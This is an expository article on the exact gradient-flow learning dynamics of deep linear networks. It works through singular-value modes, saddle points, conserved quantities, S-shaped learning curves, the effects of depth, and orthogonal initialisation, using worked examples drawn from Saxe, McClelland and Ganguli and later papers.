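# Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks and what they predict about learned representations

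## Linear networks, gradient descent and the singular value decomposition

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then, in networks used in practice, applies a nonlinear function to the result. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear function, leaving only a product of matrices. Since that product is itself a matrix, extra layers don't expand what the network can compute, but they do change how it learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In a deep linear network, it produces long plateaus separated by sudden improvements, much as it does in nonlinear networks.

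Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave a complete description of the error surface of linear networks at a time when linear units had a reputation for being uninteresting. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, then solved the training dynamics for a special class of starting weights, and other researchers have since solved further cases. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey the mathematics, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the model among the solvable settings that might lead to a general theory. These solutions are attractive because they let us work out, without experiments, which parts of a task a network learns first and what its inner layer looks like after training.

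### The gradient-flow equations

Take P training examples, each an input vector x with a target vector y. A two-layer network has two weight matrices, W1 from the input to a layer of hidden units and W2 from the hidden units to the output, and its output is W2W1x. (Saxe and colleagues count layers of neurons and call the same network three-layer.) Training lowers the squared error

E = ½ · sum over examples of ‖y − W2W1x‖².

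Gradient descent depends on the data only through two matrices. The input correlation matrix Σxx is the sum of x xᵀ over the P examples, and the input-output correlation matrix Σyx is the sum of y xᵀ. Using averages instead of sums would only slow learning by a factor of P at the same learning rate.

To find the gradient, write e = y − W2W1x for the error on one example. A small change dW1 moves the output by W2 dW1 x and so changes E by minus the sum of eᵀW2 dW1 x. The steepest way down is therefore to change W1 in proportion to the sum of W2ᵀe xᵀ. The sum of e xᵀ is just Σyx − W2W1Σxx, and the same reasoning works for W2. If the learning rate η is very small, the steps merge into a continuous motion, gradient flow, which obeys

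τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ (Σyx − W2W1Σxx)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σxx) W1ᵀ

with τ = 1/η. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. It acts on each layer only after multiplication by the other layer's weights.

The learning dynamics are nonlinear because the network multiplies its two weight matrices. With a single weight matrix W, the equation would be τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx, which is linear, and its solutions approach their final values exponentially. With two matrices, the equations contain products such as W2ᵀW2W1, which are cubic in the weights. The smallest such network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. With x = 1 and target s, its equations are τ dw1/dt = w2(s − w2w1) and τ dw2/dt = w1(s − w2w1). For s = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the target perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has error ½, so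 the error surface is not convex. Both derivatives vanish at (0, 0), but it is a saddle point because the error falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network that starts near this point moves very slowly at first, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight's size.

### Modes

For larger networks the equations couple every weight to every other. The singular value decomposition is the tool that brings order into them. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

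Σyx = s1 u1v1ᵀ + s2 u2v2ᵀ + …

where the v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of inputs, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of outputs, and the singular values s are non-negative numbers in descending order. One piece is a mode.

Suppose the data consist of two items, A and B, each with its own input unit. A has the input (1, 0) and the target (3, 1), and B has the input (0, 1) and the target (3, −1). Then Σxx is the identity, and Σyx has the rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). The first mode has the input direction v1 = (1, 1)/√2, the output direction u1 = (1, 0) and the strength s1 = 3√2 ≈ 4.24. The second has v2 = (1, −1)/√2, u2 = (0, 1) and s2 = √2 ≈ 1.41. The product s1 u1 v1ᵀ has the rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), s2 u2 v2ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the two add up to Σyx.

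A mode therefore pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. In this example, the first mode pairs what A and B have in common with the output feature they share, and the second pairs the difference between them with the feature on which they differ. Neither mode corresponds to a single input unit or a single item.

### Where training can stop

Gradient descent can converge only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Baldi and Hornik classified these points for a network with p hidden units, assuming that Σxx is invertible and that the matrix ΣyxΣxx⁻¹Σyxᵀ has distinct positive eigenvalues. If both weight matrices have full rank at a stationary point, the network computes the ordinary least-squares regression of the targets on the inputs, then projects the result onto p eigenvectors of that matrix. The point is a minimum if these are the p eigenvectors with the largest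 eigenvalues. All other stationary points, including those with rank-deficient weights, are saddles.

When Σxx is the identity, the eigenvectors are the output directions u and the eigenvalues are the squared strengths, so choosing eigenvectors means choosing modes. A network with too few hidden units for all the modes ends with as many of the strongest ones as it has hidden units, and these form the best approximation to Σyx of that rank. In the example, a network with one hidden unit ends up producing (3, 0) for both items. It gets the common feature right but misses the distinction between the items, which leaves an error of 1. The network could also sit at a point where it has only the second mode, with an error of 9. But if its output weights tilt by an angle θ from u2 towards u1, and the input weights adjust to match, the error becomes 9 − 8 sin²θ, which is below 9 for even a small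 tilt. Baldi and Hornik's general proof uses the same tilt, from a direction the network has towards a stronger one it lacks.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result to any number of layers, proving a conjecture from 1989. Training can still be slow near saddles. Baldi and Hornik accepted that gradient descent could in principle get stuck at one, though they thought it unlikely in practice. In a conference paper from the same period, Baldi added that saddles with lower error are harder to leave because fewer directions lead away from them. Wendin and Altafini count 2^(d−k) − 1 unstable families of directions when the network has learned k of the d modes. In the two-item example, that gives three at zero weights and one after the network learns the first mode. Networks with three or more weight matrices also have saddles that Kawaguchi calls "bad",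 where the matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalue. The error surface near these can be almost flat, which can make training very slow.

### What training preserves

The landscape determines the function that the network ends with, but not the weights. Baldi and Hornik point out that replacing W2 by W2C and W1 by C⁻¹W1, for any invertible matrix C, leaves the output unchanged. A conserved quantity largely determines which of these infinitely many factorisations training reaches.

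Write G for the bracket Σyx − W2W1Σxx. By the product rule and the two flow equations,

τ d(W2ᵀW2)/dt = W1GᵀW2 + W2ᵀGW1ᵀ

τ d(W1W1ᵀ)/dt = W2ᵀGW1ᵀ + W1GᵀW2.

The right-hand sides are equal, so W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ never changes. The argument doesn't require whitening, but it does assume very small steps. With finite steps, the difference drifts by an amount of order η² per step. For a single mode, Saxe and colleagues trace this conservation law to a symmetry, since multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the other by it does not change the error. Wendin and Altafini prove the law for each pair of neighbouring layers in networks of any depth, writing the difference with the opposite sign.

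If the preserved matrix is a multiple λ of the identity, the weights are called λ-balanced, and λ measures how much larger the second layer is than the first. Weights with λ = 0 are called balanced. In the one-unit network, the preserved quantity is w2² − w1². If the target is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, both end at 1. If w1 instead starts at 2 and w2 at 0, they end at about 2.06 and 0.49. The final output is the same in both cases, but in the second case the first layer hardly changes during training.

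### Hidden representations, rich and lazy learning

The hidden representation of an input is the activity it causes in the hidden units, W1x. Individual hidden units are a poor basis for comparing networks, because rotating the hidden space changes them all without changing the function the network computes. Wendin and Altafini show that such a rotation also commutes with gradient flow, so rotating the starting weights rotates the whole trajectory in the same way. The similarity matrix removes this ambiguity because rotation does not affect it. It contains the inner products between the hidden representations of all pairs of inputs, and equals XᵀW1ᵀW1X if the columns of X are the inputs.

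The hidden-layer similarity between A and B, however, depends on the factorisation. One network that solves the two-item task has W1 equal to the identity and W2 = Σyx, which gives A and B a similarity of zero. A balanced solution has W1ᵀW1 = s1v1v1ᵀ + s2v2v2ᵀ, which gives each item an inner product of 2.83 with itself and 1.41 with the other. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in whether they represent A and B as similar, and only the course of training determines which solution is reached.

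The second object to follow is the neural tangent kernel. For a network with one output, *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) defines it as the inner product between the gradient of the output at one input and the gradient at another, both taken with respect to all the weights. It says how far a training step on one example moves the output on another. For the two-layer linear network, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, give it in closed form. For inputs x and x′ it is

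(xᵀW1ᵀW1x′) I + (xᵀx′) W2W2ᵀ.

The first term comes from changes to W2 and contains the similarity of the two hidden representations. The second comes from changes to W1 and contains the similarity of the raw inputs.

In lazy learning the hidden representation hardly changes and the kernel stays nearly constant, so the outputs obey a linear equation, as they would in a model with fixed features. In rich learning the representation changes to reflect the task. For deep linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the rich regime as a passage from saddle to saddle in which each escape raises the rank of the solution by one. The one-unit network is in the rich regime when it starts from (w1, w2) = (0.01, 0.01), where the kernel, w1² + w2², grows from 0.0002 to 2. It is in the lazy regime when it starts from (2, 0), where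 the kernel grows from 4 to about 4.47. But the kernel can stay nearly constant while the hidden representation changes substantially. From (0, 2) the kernel changes just as little as from (2, 0), but the hidden representation grows from zero.

Very wide networks are lazy under standard normalisation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime at infinite width to the relation between width, learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. Width alone does not determine the regime, since Wendin and Altafini cite lazy learning in networks of finite width and ways to avoid it in infinitely wide ones. Dominé and colleagues add that even small starting weights can produce lazy learning if one layer is much larger than the other.

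### What counts as an exact solution

In this literature, an exact solution is a formula that gives the weights, or products of them, at every time t, given the starting weights and the data. Baldi and Hornik's theorem describes only the places where training can end, so it is not an exact solution. The solution of Saxe and colleagues gives the strength of each mode in the network as an S-shaped function of time. Dominé and colleagues solve a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation, for the products W2W1, W1ᵀW1 and W2W2ᵀ. Together with the inputs, these products determine the output, the similarity matrix and the kernel.

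Such formulas rely on much the same assumptions from case to case. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that Σxx is the identity, which leaves Σyx as the only matrix that drives learning. Without whitening, the directions in which the inputs vary most may not match the modes, in which case the two interfere. Whitening is a common preprocessing step, but raw data are rarely white. The second assumption is that gradient descent takes small steps, each computed from all the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* describes gradient flow as well understood, but the dynamics under the usual practice of estimating each step from a few random examples remain unsolved for fully connected linear networks in the rich regime.

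The assumption about the starting weights needs the most care. Let a = W1v be the hidden activity that a mode's input direction causes, and b = W2ᵀu the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. Saxe and colleagues show that, with whitened inputs, the error splits into two sums (apart from constants). The first contains (s − a·b)² for each mode, which shrinks as a and b align and grow until a·b reaches s. The second contains (a·b)² for every a and b from different modes, so it penalises overlap between modes in the hidden space. An aligned start gives every mode its own perpendicular hidden direction. The second sum is then zero and stays zero, so each mode evolves independently. Wendin and Altafini call this start "decoupled" and use "aligned" for a weaker condition, that neighbouring layers match each other whether or not they match the task. Training does not in general preserve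 the weaker condition, but it does preserve balance, and small random weights are close to balanced.

Researchers dispute how far real networks meet these conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) sees no reason to believe that standard networks are balanced under practical initialisation. Dominé and colleagues offer a partial answer: under LeCun initialisation, a common random scheme, W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity as the network widens. The conditions therefore hold approximately for very wide networks, as they do for networks with tiny weights. Neither argument applies to a narrow network with weights of ordinary size, so there the formulas are approximations that only simulation can check. The order of learning is not fully settled even within the theory. Networks that start near zero typically learn the strongest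 mode first, but Wendin and Altafini describe balanced, decoupled starts for which this fails because a weaker mode begins with a head start. They write that it is not yet clear whether the usual order returns whenever the modes interact.

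## Two layers starting from small aligned weights

With whitened inputs, very small steps and aligned initial weights, gradient flow on a two-layer network splits into a separate equation for each mode. Saxe and colleagues solved that equation. Their main result is that the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength. The derivation below follows theirs, with Σxx and Σyx as sums over the examples and τ = 1/η.

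### How modes interact

Put the input directions v into the columns of a matrix V, the output directions u into the columns of U, and the strengths on the diagonal of S, so that Σyx = USVᵀ. Then write the weights as W1 = M1Vᵀ and W2 = UM2. The new matrices M1 and M2 hold the same weights, measured along the task's own directions. Substituting them into the flow equations with Σxx equal to the identity gives

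τ dM1/dt = M2ᵀ (S − M2M1)

τ dM2/dt = (S − M2M1) M1ᵀ.

U and V only rotate or reflect the axes, so these equations describe the same trajectory as before. They now depend on the data only through the diagonal matrix S.

The columns of M1 and the rows of M2 are the vectors a and b from the previous section, now numbered by mode. In terms of these vectors, the equations become

τ dai/dt = (si − ai·bi) bi − sum over j ≠ i of (ai·bj) bj

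τ dbi/dt = (si − ai·bi) ai − sum over j ≠ i of (bi·aj) aj.

The error splits into two sums, and each sum produces one kind of term. Saxe and colleagues call the first term in each line cooperation because it draws ai and bi together, and the remaining terms competition because they push vectors from different modes apart.

Competition is easiest to see once the network has learned a strong mode. Suppose a1 and b1 both equal √s1 times a unit vector r, and a weaker mode has small weights a2 = b2 = x·r in the same hidden direction. To leading order, the cooperative term adds s2x to τ dx/dt and the competitive term subtracts s1x, so τ dx/dt = (s2 − s1)x and x shrinks. Any part of the weaker mode's weights that is perpendicular to r still grows at rate s2/τ, so the weaker mode ends up in a hidden direction of its own.

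In an aligned start, ai and bi both point along a unit vector ri, which is orthogonal to the vectors of the other modes. The competitive terms are therefore zero, and they stay zero because the cooperative terms change ai and bi only along ri.

One can construct such a start by computing the singular value decomposition of the task and setting W1 = RD1Vᵀ and W2 = UD2Rᵀ, where D1 and D2 are diagonal and R is any orthogonal matrix. This is impractical for training because it requires the solution in advance. Saxe and colleagues use it because it approximates what happens from small random weights, for reasons given in a later section. If the network has fewer hidden units than the task has modes, they assign the available directions to the strongest modes and set all other weights to zero. The formula therefore cannot explain why the network learns those modes, since they were chosen in the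 initial weights.

### The S-shaped learning curve

On an aligned start, two numbers describe a mode completely: the length a of its input-side weights along r, and the length b of its output-side weights. They obey

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

which are the equations of the network with a single hidden unit from the previous section. A large aligned network is therefore a collection of one-unit networks that train side by side.

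The strength of the mode in the network is the product u = ab. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, a² + b² is just 2u, and so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its resources. The fraction 1/(u(s − u)) equals (1/s)(1/u + 1/(s − u)), so integrating from a starting strength u0 gives

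t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u(s − u0) / (u0(s − u)) ],

and solving for u gives

u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0).

While u is far below s, it grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ. If u0 is small, this growth still looks like a plateau, because the mode contributes almost nothing to the output until u has doubled many times. After that, u rises steeply and then closes the remaining gap to s exponentially, at the same rate.

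The condition a = b can be relaxed. Gradient flow preserves c = a² − b², and since a² + b² equals √(c² + 4u²), the general equation is τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²)(s − u). For small random weights, a² and b² are the squared lengths of random vectors with one entry per hidden unit, so they are nearly equal in a wide layer. Saxe and colleagues solve the unequal case with hyperbolic functions and find that the learning time still depends on 1/s when c is small. If c is much larger than s, the equation approaches τ du/dt = c(s − u), and the learning time no longer depends on s. The formula also requires u0 to be positive. A mode that starts with a = −b converges to the saddle at zero.

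### Learning time with two matrices and with one

A mode never reaches s exactly, so any learning time needs a cutoff. If u starts at a small value ε and counts as learned at s − ε, the integral gives

t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

Ignoring the logarithm, a mode that is twice as strong takes half as long to learn. Gradient flow approximates discrete gradient descent well only if the fastest mode takes many iterations to learn, so η must be far below 1/s1.

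Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compare this with a network that has a single weight matrix. There the strength w of a mode obeys τ dw/dt = s − w, and the solution is

w(t) = s(1 − exp(−t/τ)) + w0·exp(−t/τ).

The strength s sets the height of this curve but not its rate. Every mode covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time, and the time to come within ε of the target, about τ·ln(s/ε), grows only logarithmically with s. In the two-layer network, each layer's weights also change at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, so a stronger mode builds up the weights that drive its own growth.

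### A numerical example

In this example, the strengths are 2.646, 1.732 and 1, and every mode starts at u0 = 0.001. The strengths are the singular values √7, √3 and 1 of a small matrix of four items and seven properties, with the value 1 occurring twice. Saxe and colleagues use this matrix, multiplied by a constant, in the 2018 paper. All four items share one property, each of two pairs shares one more, and each item has one of its own.

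A mode is half learned (u = s/2) at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u0 − 1), which is 1.49τ, 2.15τ and 3.45τ for the three strengths. In the network with one matrix, all modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ. The table shows each mode's strength as a percentage of its final value.

| Time | s = 2.646 | s = 1.732 | s = 1 | One matrix, any s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 7% | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2τ | 94% | 37% | 5% | 86% |
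| 3τ | 100% | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At 2τ, the two-layer network has nearly finished learning the strongest mode and has barely begun learning the weakest, which never happens in the single-matrix network.

The half-learning times are only approximately inversely proportional to the strengths. The weakest mode takes 2.32 times as long as the strongest, while the ratio of the strengths is 2.65. The difference comes from the logarithm, which is larger for a strong mode because it must grow by a larger factor from the same u0. If u0 falls to 10⁻⁶, the times become 2.79τ, 4.15τ and 6.91τ, and the ratio of the longest to the shortest rises to 2.47. This ratio approaches 2.65 as the starting weights go to zero.

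Smaller starting weights also make the stages more distinct. A mode takes 2.20τ/s to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting value, but it takes longer to reach 10% from a smaller start. For the mode with s = 1, reaching 10% takes 2.35τ from u0 = 0.001 and 5.81τ from u0 = 10⁻⁶. Saxe and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that the transition's share of total training time goes to zero as the starting strength does. In a single-matrix network, the curve starts to rise at once, however small the weights are.

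The error follows the same pattern. Apart from a constant, it equals half the sum of (s − u)² over the modes, so in this example it starts near 6, falls to 2.5 when the network learns the strongest mode and to 1 with the next, and reaches 0 with the last two. But with u0 = 0.001, the transitions overlap too much for the steps to be distinct. Learning strictly one mode at a time is an idealisation for very small starting weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists other factors that strengthen the preference for strong modes: greater depth, more noise from small batches of examples, and an explicit penalty on large weights.

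The order also depends on all modes starting at a similar strength. A mode with s = 1 that starts at 0.1 reaches half strength at 1.10τ, before either of the stronger modes in the example. Moderate differences in u0 matter less, because the learning time depends on u0 only logarithmically.

The strongest-first order is a property of gradient descent on a product of matrices, and another optimiser can change it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser that keeps the singular vectors of each gradient matrix but makes its nonzero singular values equal. From an aligned start, a and b then grow at the same constant speed in every mode until their product reaches s, so the weakest mode finishes first. The paper also finds that under ordinary gradient descent, modes of exactly equal strength emerge together, as the last two do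 in the example.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others

Whitening is a stronger assumption than the derivation needs. Saxe and colleagues extend the solution to inputs with Σxx = VDVᵀ, where D is diagonal. This allows the inputs to vary by different amounts d along different directions, as long as those directions are the input directions of the modes. The bracket in the flow equations becomes S − M2M1D, which is still diagonal on an aligned start, and each mode follows

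τ du/dt = 2u(s − du).

Its solution is u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (d(exp(2st/τ) − 1) + s/u0). The exponent contains s but not d, so the input-output correlation sets the growth rate. As t increases, u(t) approaches s/d, the ordinary regression coefficient.

When a network is trained to reproduce its own input, Σyx equals Σxx, so s = d in every mode and all modes end at a strength of 1. Suppose the inputs have variance 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. Starting from u0 = 0.001, the first mode is half learned at 1.73τ and the second at 6.91τ. The network learns the same coefficient in both directions, but takes four times as long in the direction where the inputs vary less.

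In a single-matrix network, τ dw/dt = s − dw, so the input variance d affects both the endpoint and how fast w approaches it. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses the same kind of solution to contrast this network with the two-layer one. Two modes with equal s and unequal d grow at the same initial rate in the two-layer network, but approach their endpoints at different rates in the single-matrix network. Two modes with equal d and unequal s grow at different initial rates in the two-layer network, but approach their endpoints at the same rate in the single-matrix network.

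With whitened inputs, learning a mode lowers the error by s²/2, so the strongest mode, which the network learns first, also reduces the error most. With unequal input variances, the reduction is s²/(2d), where d is the mode's input variance, so the network may first learn a mode that reduces the error less. Suppose one mode has a coefficient of 3 and input variance 0.2, and another has a coefficient of 0.5 and input variance 4. Their correlations are s = 0.6 and s = 2. From u0 = 0.001, the network half-learns the second mode at 1.55τ and the first at 6.67τ, although learning the first removes 0.9 of error and learning the second removes 0.5. Rescaling the inputs would change this order without changing the function to be learned.

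This extension still requires the axes of the inputs to match those of the task. Saxe and colleagues checked this condition on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that Σxx is approximately diagonal in the basis V. In the journal version of *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli report that input correlations can speed up or slow learning, depending on whether they align with the input directions that matter for the task.

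When the axes don't match, the modes of Σyx no longer evolve separately. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae studied a two-layer network with one output, so Σyx has only one mode, in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026). The inputs had a large variance in one direction and a smaller, equal variance in all others. Starting from small weights, the network first grew along the input-output correlation, then turned sharply and moved towards the true target.

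Their main simulation used 30 input dimensions, 50 hidden units and a variance 21 times larger in the special direction. The target direction lay about 73° from the special direction. Multiplying the target by the input covariance gives a correlation only about 9° from the special direction, so the network first learned a direction quite different from the target. During that phase the error stayed on a plateau and then fell sharply, much as the formula for one mode would suggest. The error then declined smoothly as the network corrected the direction, which the formula does not capture. Watanabe and colleagues reduce this case to two equations and derive timescales for both phases, but they note that closed formulas usually cannot be derived for general input correlations.

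*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) gives a more general condition for this kind of solution. It studies a model whose outputs are quadratic in the weights, with the solved linear networks as a special case. The weights follow independent logistic equations if the space divides into perpendicular parts that neither the targets nor the data covariance mix. Each part has a constant γ from the targets and a constant κ from the covariance, which replace s and d. In the two-layer linear network, an aligned start and matching input axes provide this division.

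### The weights and the hidden representation

The solution determines the individual weight matrices as well as their product. Let A(t) be the diagonal matrix of the strengths u(t). Since a = b = √u for each mode,

W1(t) = R√A(t)Vᵀ and W2(t) = U√A(t)Rᵀ.

The matrix R holds the hidden directions r. It is set by the starting weights and stays fixed during training, and the task requires only that it be orthogonal. Because of the square roots, the two layers contribute equally to every mode. For a given product ab = s, the sum a² + b² is smallest when a = b, and Saxe and colleagues (2018) prove that these weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function.

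R drops out of the similarity matrix, which equals XᵀVA(t)VᵀX, so the formula predicts how similar any two items are in the hidden layer at every moment of training. In the two-item task from the previous section, the mode that A and B share has strength 4.24 and the mode that separates them has strength 1.41. If u1 and u2 are the strengths the network has learned so far for these two modes, the inner product of each item's representation with itself is (u1 + u2)/2, and the inner product between the two representations is (u1 − u2)/2. If both modes start at 0.001, the representations start out perpendicular. By 1.5τ the shared mode has reached 4.19 and the other only 0.07, so the cosine between the representations is 0.97 and the network represents the two items as nearly the same. It separates them later, as it learns the second mode, and the cosine falls to 0.5.

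The final hidden representation also differs predictably from the outputs. In the 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues show that, for orthonormal probe inputs, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden one. W2 multiplies each mode by another √u, so the strengths enter the hidden similarities as u and the output similarities as u². In the two-item task, the outputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the hidden layer. Strong modes thus dominate the outputs more than they dominate the hidden representation. Both results depend on a = b.

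### Comparison with simulated networks

Saxe and colleagues tested the sigmoid formula on networks with small, random starting weights, so that the modes did compete. The training set had 32 items with orthogonal input patterns, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features. Each feature's value passed down a five-level binary tree, with a 0.1 probability of flipping at each step, so items on nearby branches had similar features. The networks had 32 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a starting mode strength of 10⁻⁶.

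Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network and a second network that applied tanh, a smooth function that levels off for large inputs, to its hidden units. Modes in the tanh network do not strictly have strengths, so they computed the correlation between the network's outputs and its inputs during training, expressed it in the task's singular vectors and took the diagonal entries. They plotted seven modes, from the strongest to the 31st, alongside the formula's predictions. The formula approximated both networks reasonably well. Strong modes rose before weak ones, in S-shaped curves.

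To measure the discrepancy, they compared the time at which each mode reached half its strength with the time the formula predicts, over 100 random starts. They express the difference as a fraction of the predicted time, describe it as a delay, and attribute it to competition between modes and to the tanh nonlinearity, both of which the formula leaves out. The 2018 paper adds a simulation of a linear network on the four-item data, with 16 hidden units and a starting strength of 0.0001, and the curves again follow the formula closely.

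For linear networks, these results are good evidence that the aligned start is a useful stand-in for small random weights. The tanh result is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks in general, because the task can be solved without a nonlinearity. A linear map can fit any targets for 32 orthogonal items exactly, and 32 hidden units are enough to represent it. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement is probably specific to this problem. They expect the solution to describe tanh networks well early in training, when small weights keep the hidden units in the range where tanh is almost linear, but not once the units reach the range where it levels off.

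## More than two layers

In a deep linear network with L weight matrices, the gradient for each matrix contains the product of all the others. If the weights are small, that product shrinks quickly with depth, so extra layers lengthen the plateau at the start of training. They also widen the gap between strong and weak modes. Both effects follow from an equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for a single mode at any depth.

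### The equation for one mode

In a deeper network, an aligned start requires the output singular vectors of each weight matrix to be the input singular vectors of the next, with V at the input end and U at the output end. If the inputs are also whitened, the modes evolve independently. Each mode has one weight per layer, a1 to aL, and its strength u is the product of these weights. Gradient flow on the error ½(s − u)² gives

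τ dai/dt = (s − u) · (product of all aj with j ≠ i).

As with two layers, gradient flow preserves the differences between the squares ai², so the weights of a balanced network start equal and stay equal. Writing a for their common value, u = a^L and

τ da/dt = a^(L−1) · (s − a^L).

Since du/dt = L·a^(L−1)·da/dt, the strength of the mode obeys

τ du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − u).

With L = 1 this is the linear equation of a single-matrix network, and with L = 2 it is the logistic equation behind the S-shaped curve of the previous section. As L increases beyond 2, the exponent rises from 1 towards 2. A small u then grows more slowly at first, but its growth accelerates faster than exponentially.

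The length of the plateau follows from the equation for a. While a^L is far below s, τ da/dt ≈ s·a^(L−1). For L above 2, integrating from a starting value a0 gives

a0^−(L−2) − a^−(L−2) = (L−2)st/τ.

The second term on the left soon becomes negligible as a grows, so the mode escapes from the plateau at about

t ≈ τ·a0^−(L−2) / ((L−2)s).

If every layer starts at a0 = 0.1, the escape time is about 10τ/s for three matrices and 50τ/s for four. For s = 1, the full equation gives half-learning times of 9.1τ and 49.7τ, compared with 2.3τ for two matrices. Halving a0 doubles the escape time with three matrices and quadruples it with four. With two matrices, halving a0 adds only a constant (τ/s)·ln 2.

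Depth also affects the hidden representation. In a balanced network, a mode has strength u^(l/L) after l of the L matrices, so it contributes to that layer's similarity matrix with strength u^(2l/L). The strong mode therefore becomes more dominant with each layer. In the two-item task, where the strengths are 4.24 and 1.41, the cosine between the two items in a trained network with four matrices is 0.27 in the first hidden layer, 0.5 in the second, 0.68 in the third and 0.8 at the output. This growing dominance also affects whether concepts form consistent directions, which a later section covers.

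### Why very deep networks need not be slow

The escape time compares networks with the same weight size in each layer, so a deeper network starts with a much smaller end-to-end strength u0 = a0^L. Saxe and colleagues instead held u0 fixed while increasing the depth. For very large L the equation becomes τ du/dt = L·u²(s − u), and the time needed to go from u0 to u is

t = (τ/L) · [ (1/s²)·ln( u(s − u0) / (u0(s − u)) ) + 1/(s·u0) − 1/(s·u) ].

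At a fixed learning rate, this time goes to zero as L grows. But a deep network cannot use the same learning rate as a shallow one, because its error surface curves more sharply. Near the balanced solution, the error has curvature L·s^(2−2/L) in the direction that moves all L weights of a mode together, and stable steps must be small compared with the inverse of this curvature. Saxe and colleagues therefore let the learning rate fall as 1/(L·s²) for large L. The factor L then cancels, and the number of steps approaches a finite limit. This limit exceeds the number of steps for a two-layer network by an amount roughly proportional to s/u0.

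That limit may still be large. The table shows how many steps the gradient-flow equation predicts a mode with s = 1 will need to reach 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.1/L.

| Weight matrices | Starting at u0 = 0.001 | Starting at u0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 46 |
| 4 | 670 | 50 |
| 100 | 8,990 | 56 |
| Infinite limit | 10,100 | 56 |

Depth barely increases the number of learning steps if the end-to-end strength starts near 1, but it can multiply that number by almost 90 if the strength starts small. An initial strength u0 near 1 requires precise scaling of each layer. With 100 matrices, per-layer weights of 0.993 give u0 = 0.5, while weights of 0.9 give u0 = 0.00003 and a learning time of roughly 310,000 steps. These figures count iterations, and each iteration takes more computation in a deeper network.

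Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices). They used fifteen depths, hidden layers of 1,000 units, all 50,000 training images at every step, and aligned starting weights with u0 = 0.001. At each depth they tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold soonest. As predicted, the learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rates fell roughly as one over the depth. They tested only learning speed, since linear networks classify the digits far less accurately than nonlinear ones.

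### Orthogonal starting weights and dynamical isometry

An aligned start requires the singular vectors of the task, so Saxe and colleagues looked for a random start that would also make learning time independent of depth. At the time, researchers usually drew each weight independently, with a variance of 1/N for layers of N units. This keeps the length of a typical vector roughly constant as it passes through the network. But on MNIST, deeper networks that started this way took longer to learn.

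When each starting matrix was instead a random orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW is the identity, learning time no longer grew with depth. Learning times matched those of networks whose layers had first learned to reproduce their inputs, a form of pretraining covered in a later section. The gap in learning time between orthogonal and scaled random weights was modest at around six layers, the depth of large applications in 2013, and grew in deeper networks.

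The difference lies in the singular values of the product of all the matrices. An orthogonal matrix has singular values all equal to 1, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the end-to-end map neither stretches nor shrinks any direction, whatever the depth. The singular values of a Gaussian matrix vary around 1. Their average square is 1, which is why the matrix preserves typical lengths, but the average logarithm of their squares is about −1 for large N. Determinants multiply, so these average logarithms add across layers. After ten layers the geometric mean of the singular values is about e⁻⁵, or 0.007, while the average of their squares is still 1. Most of the singular values must therefore be tiny and a few very large. Saxe and colleagues found this pattern numerically in products of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices.

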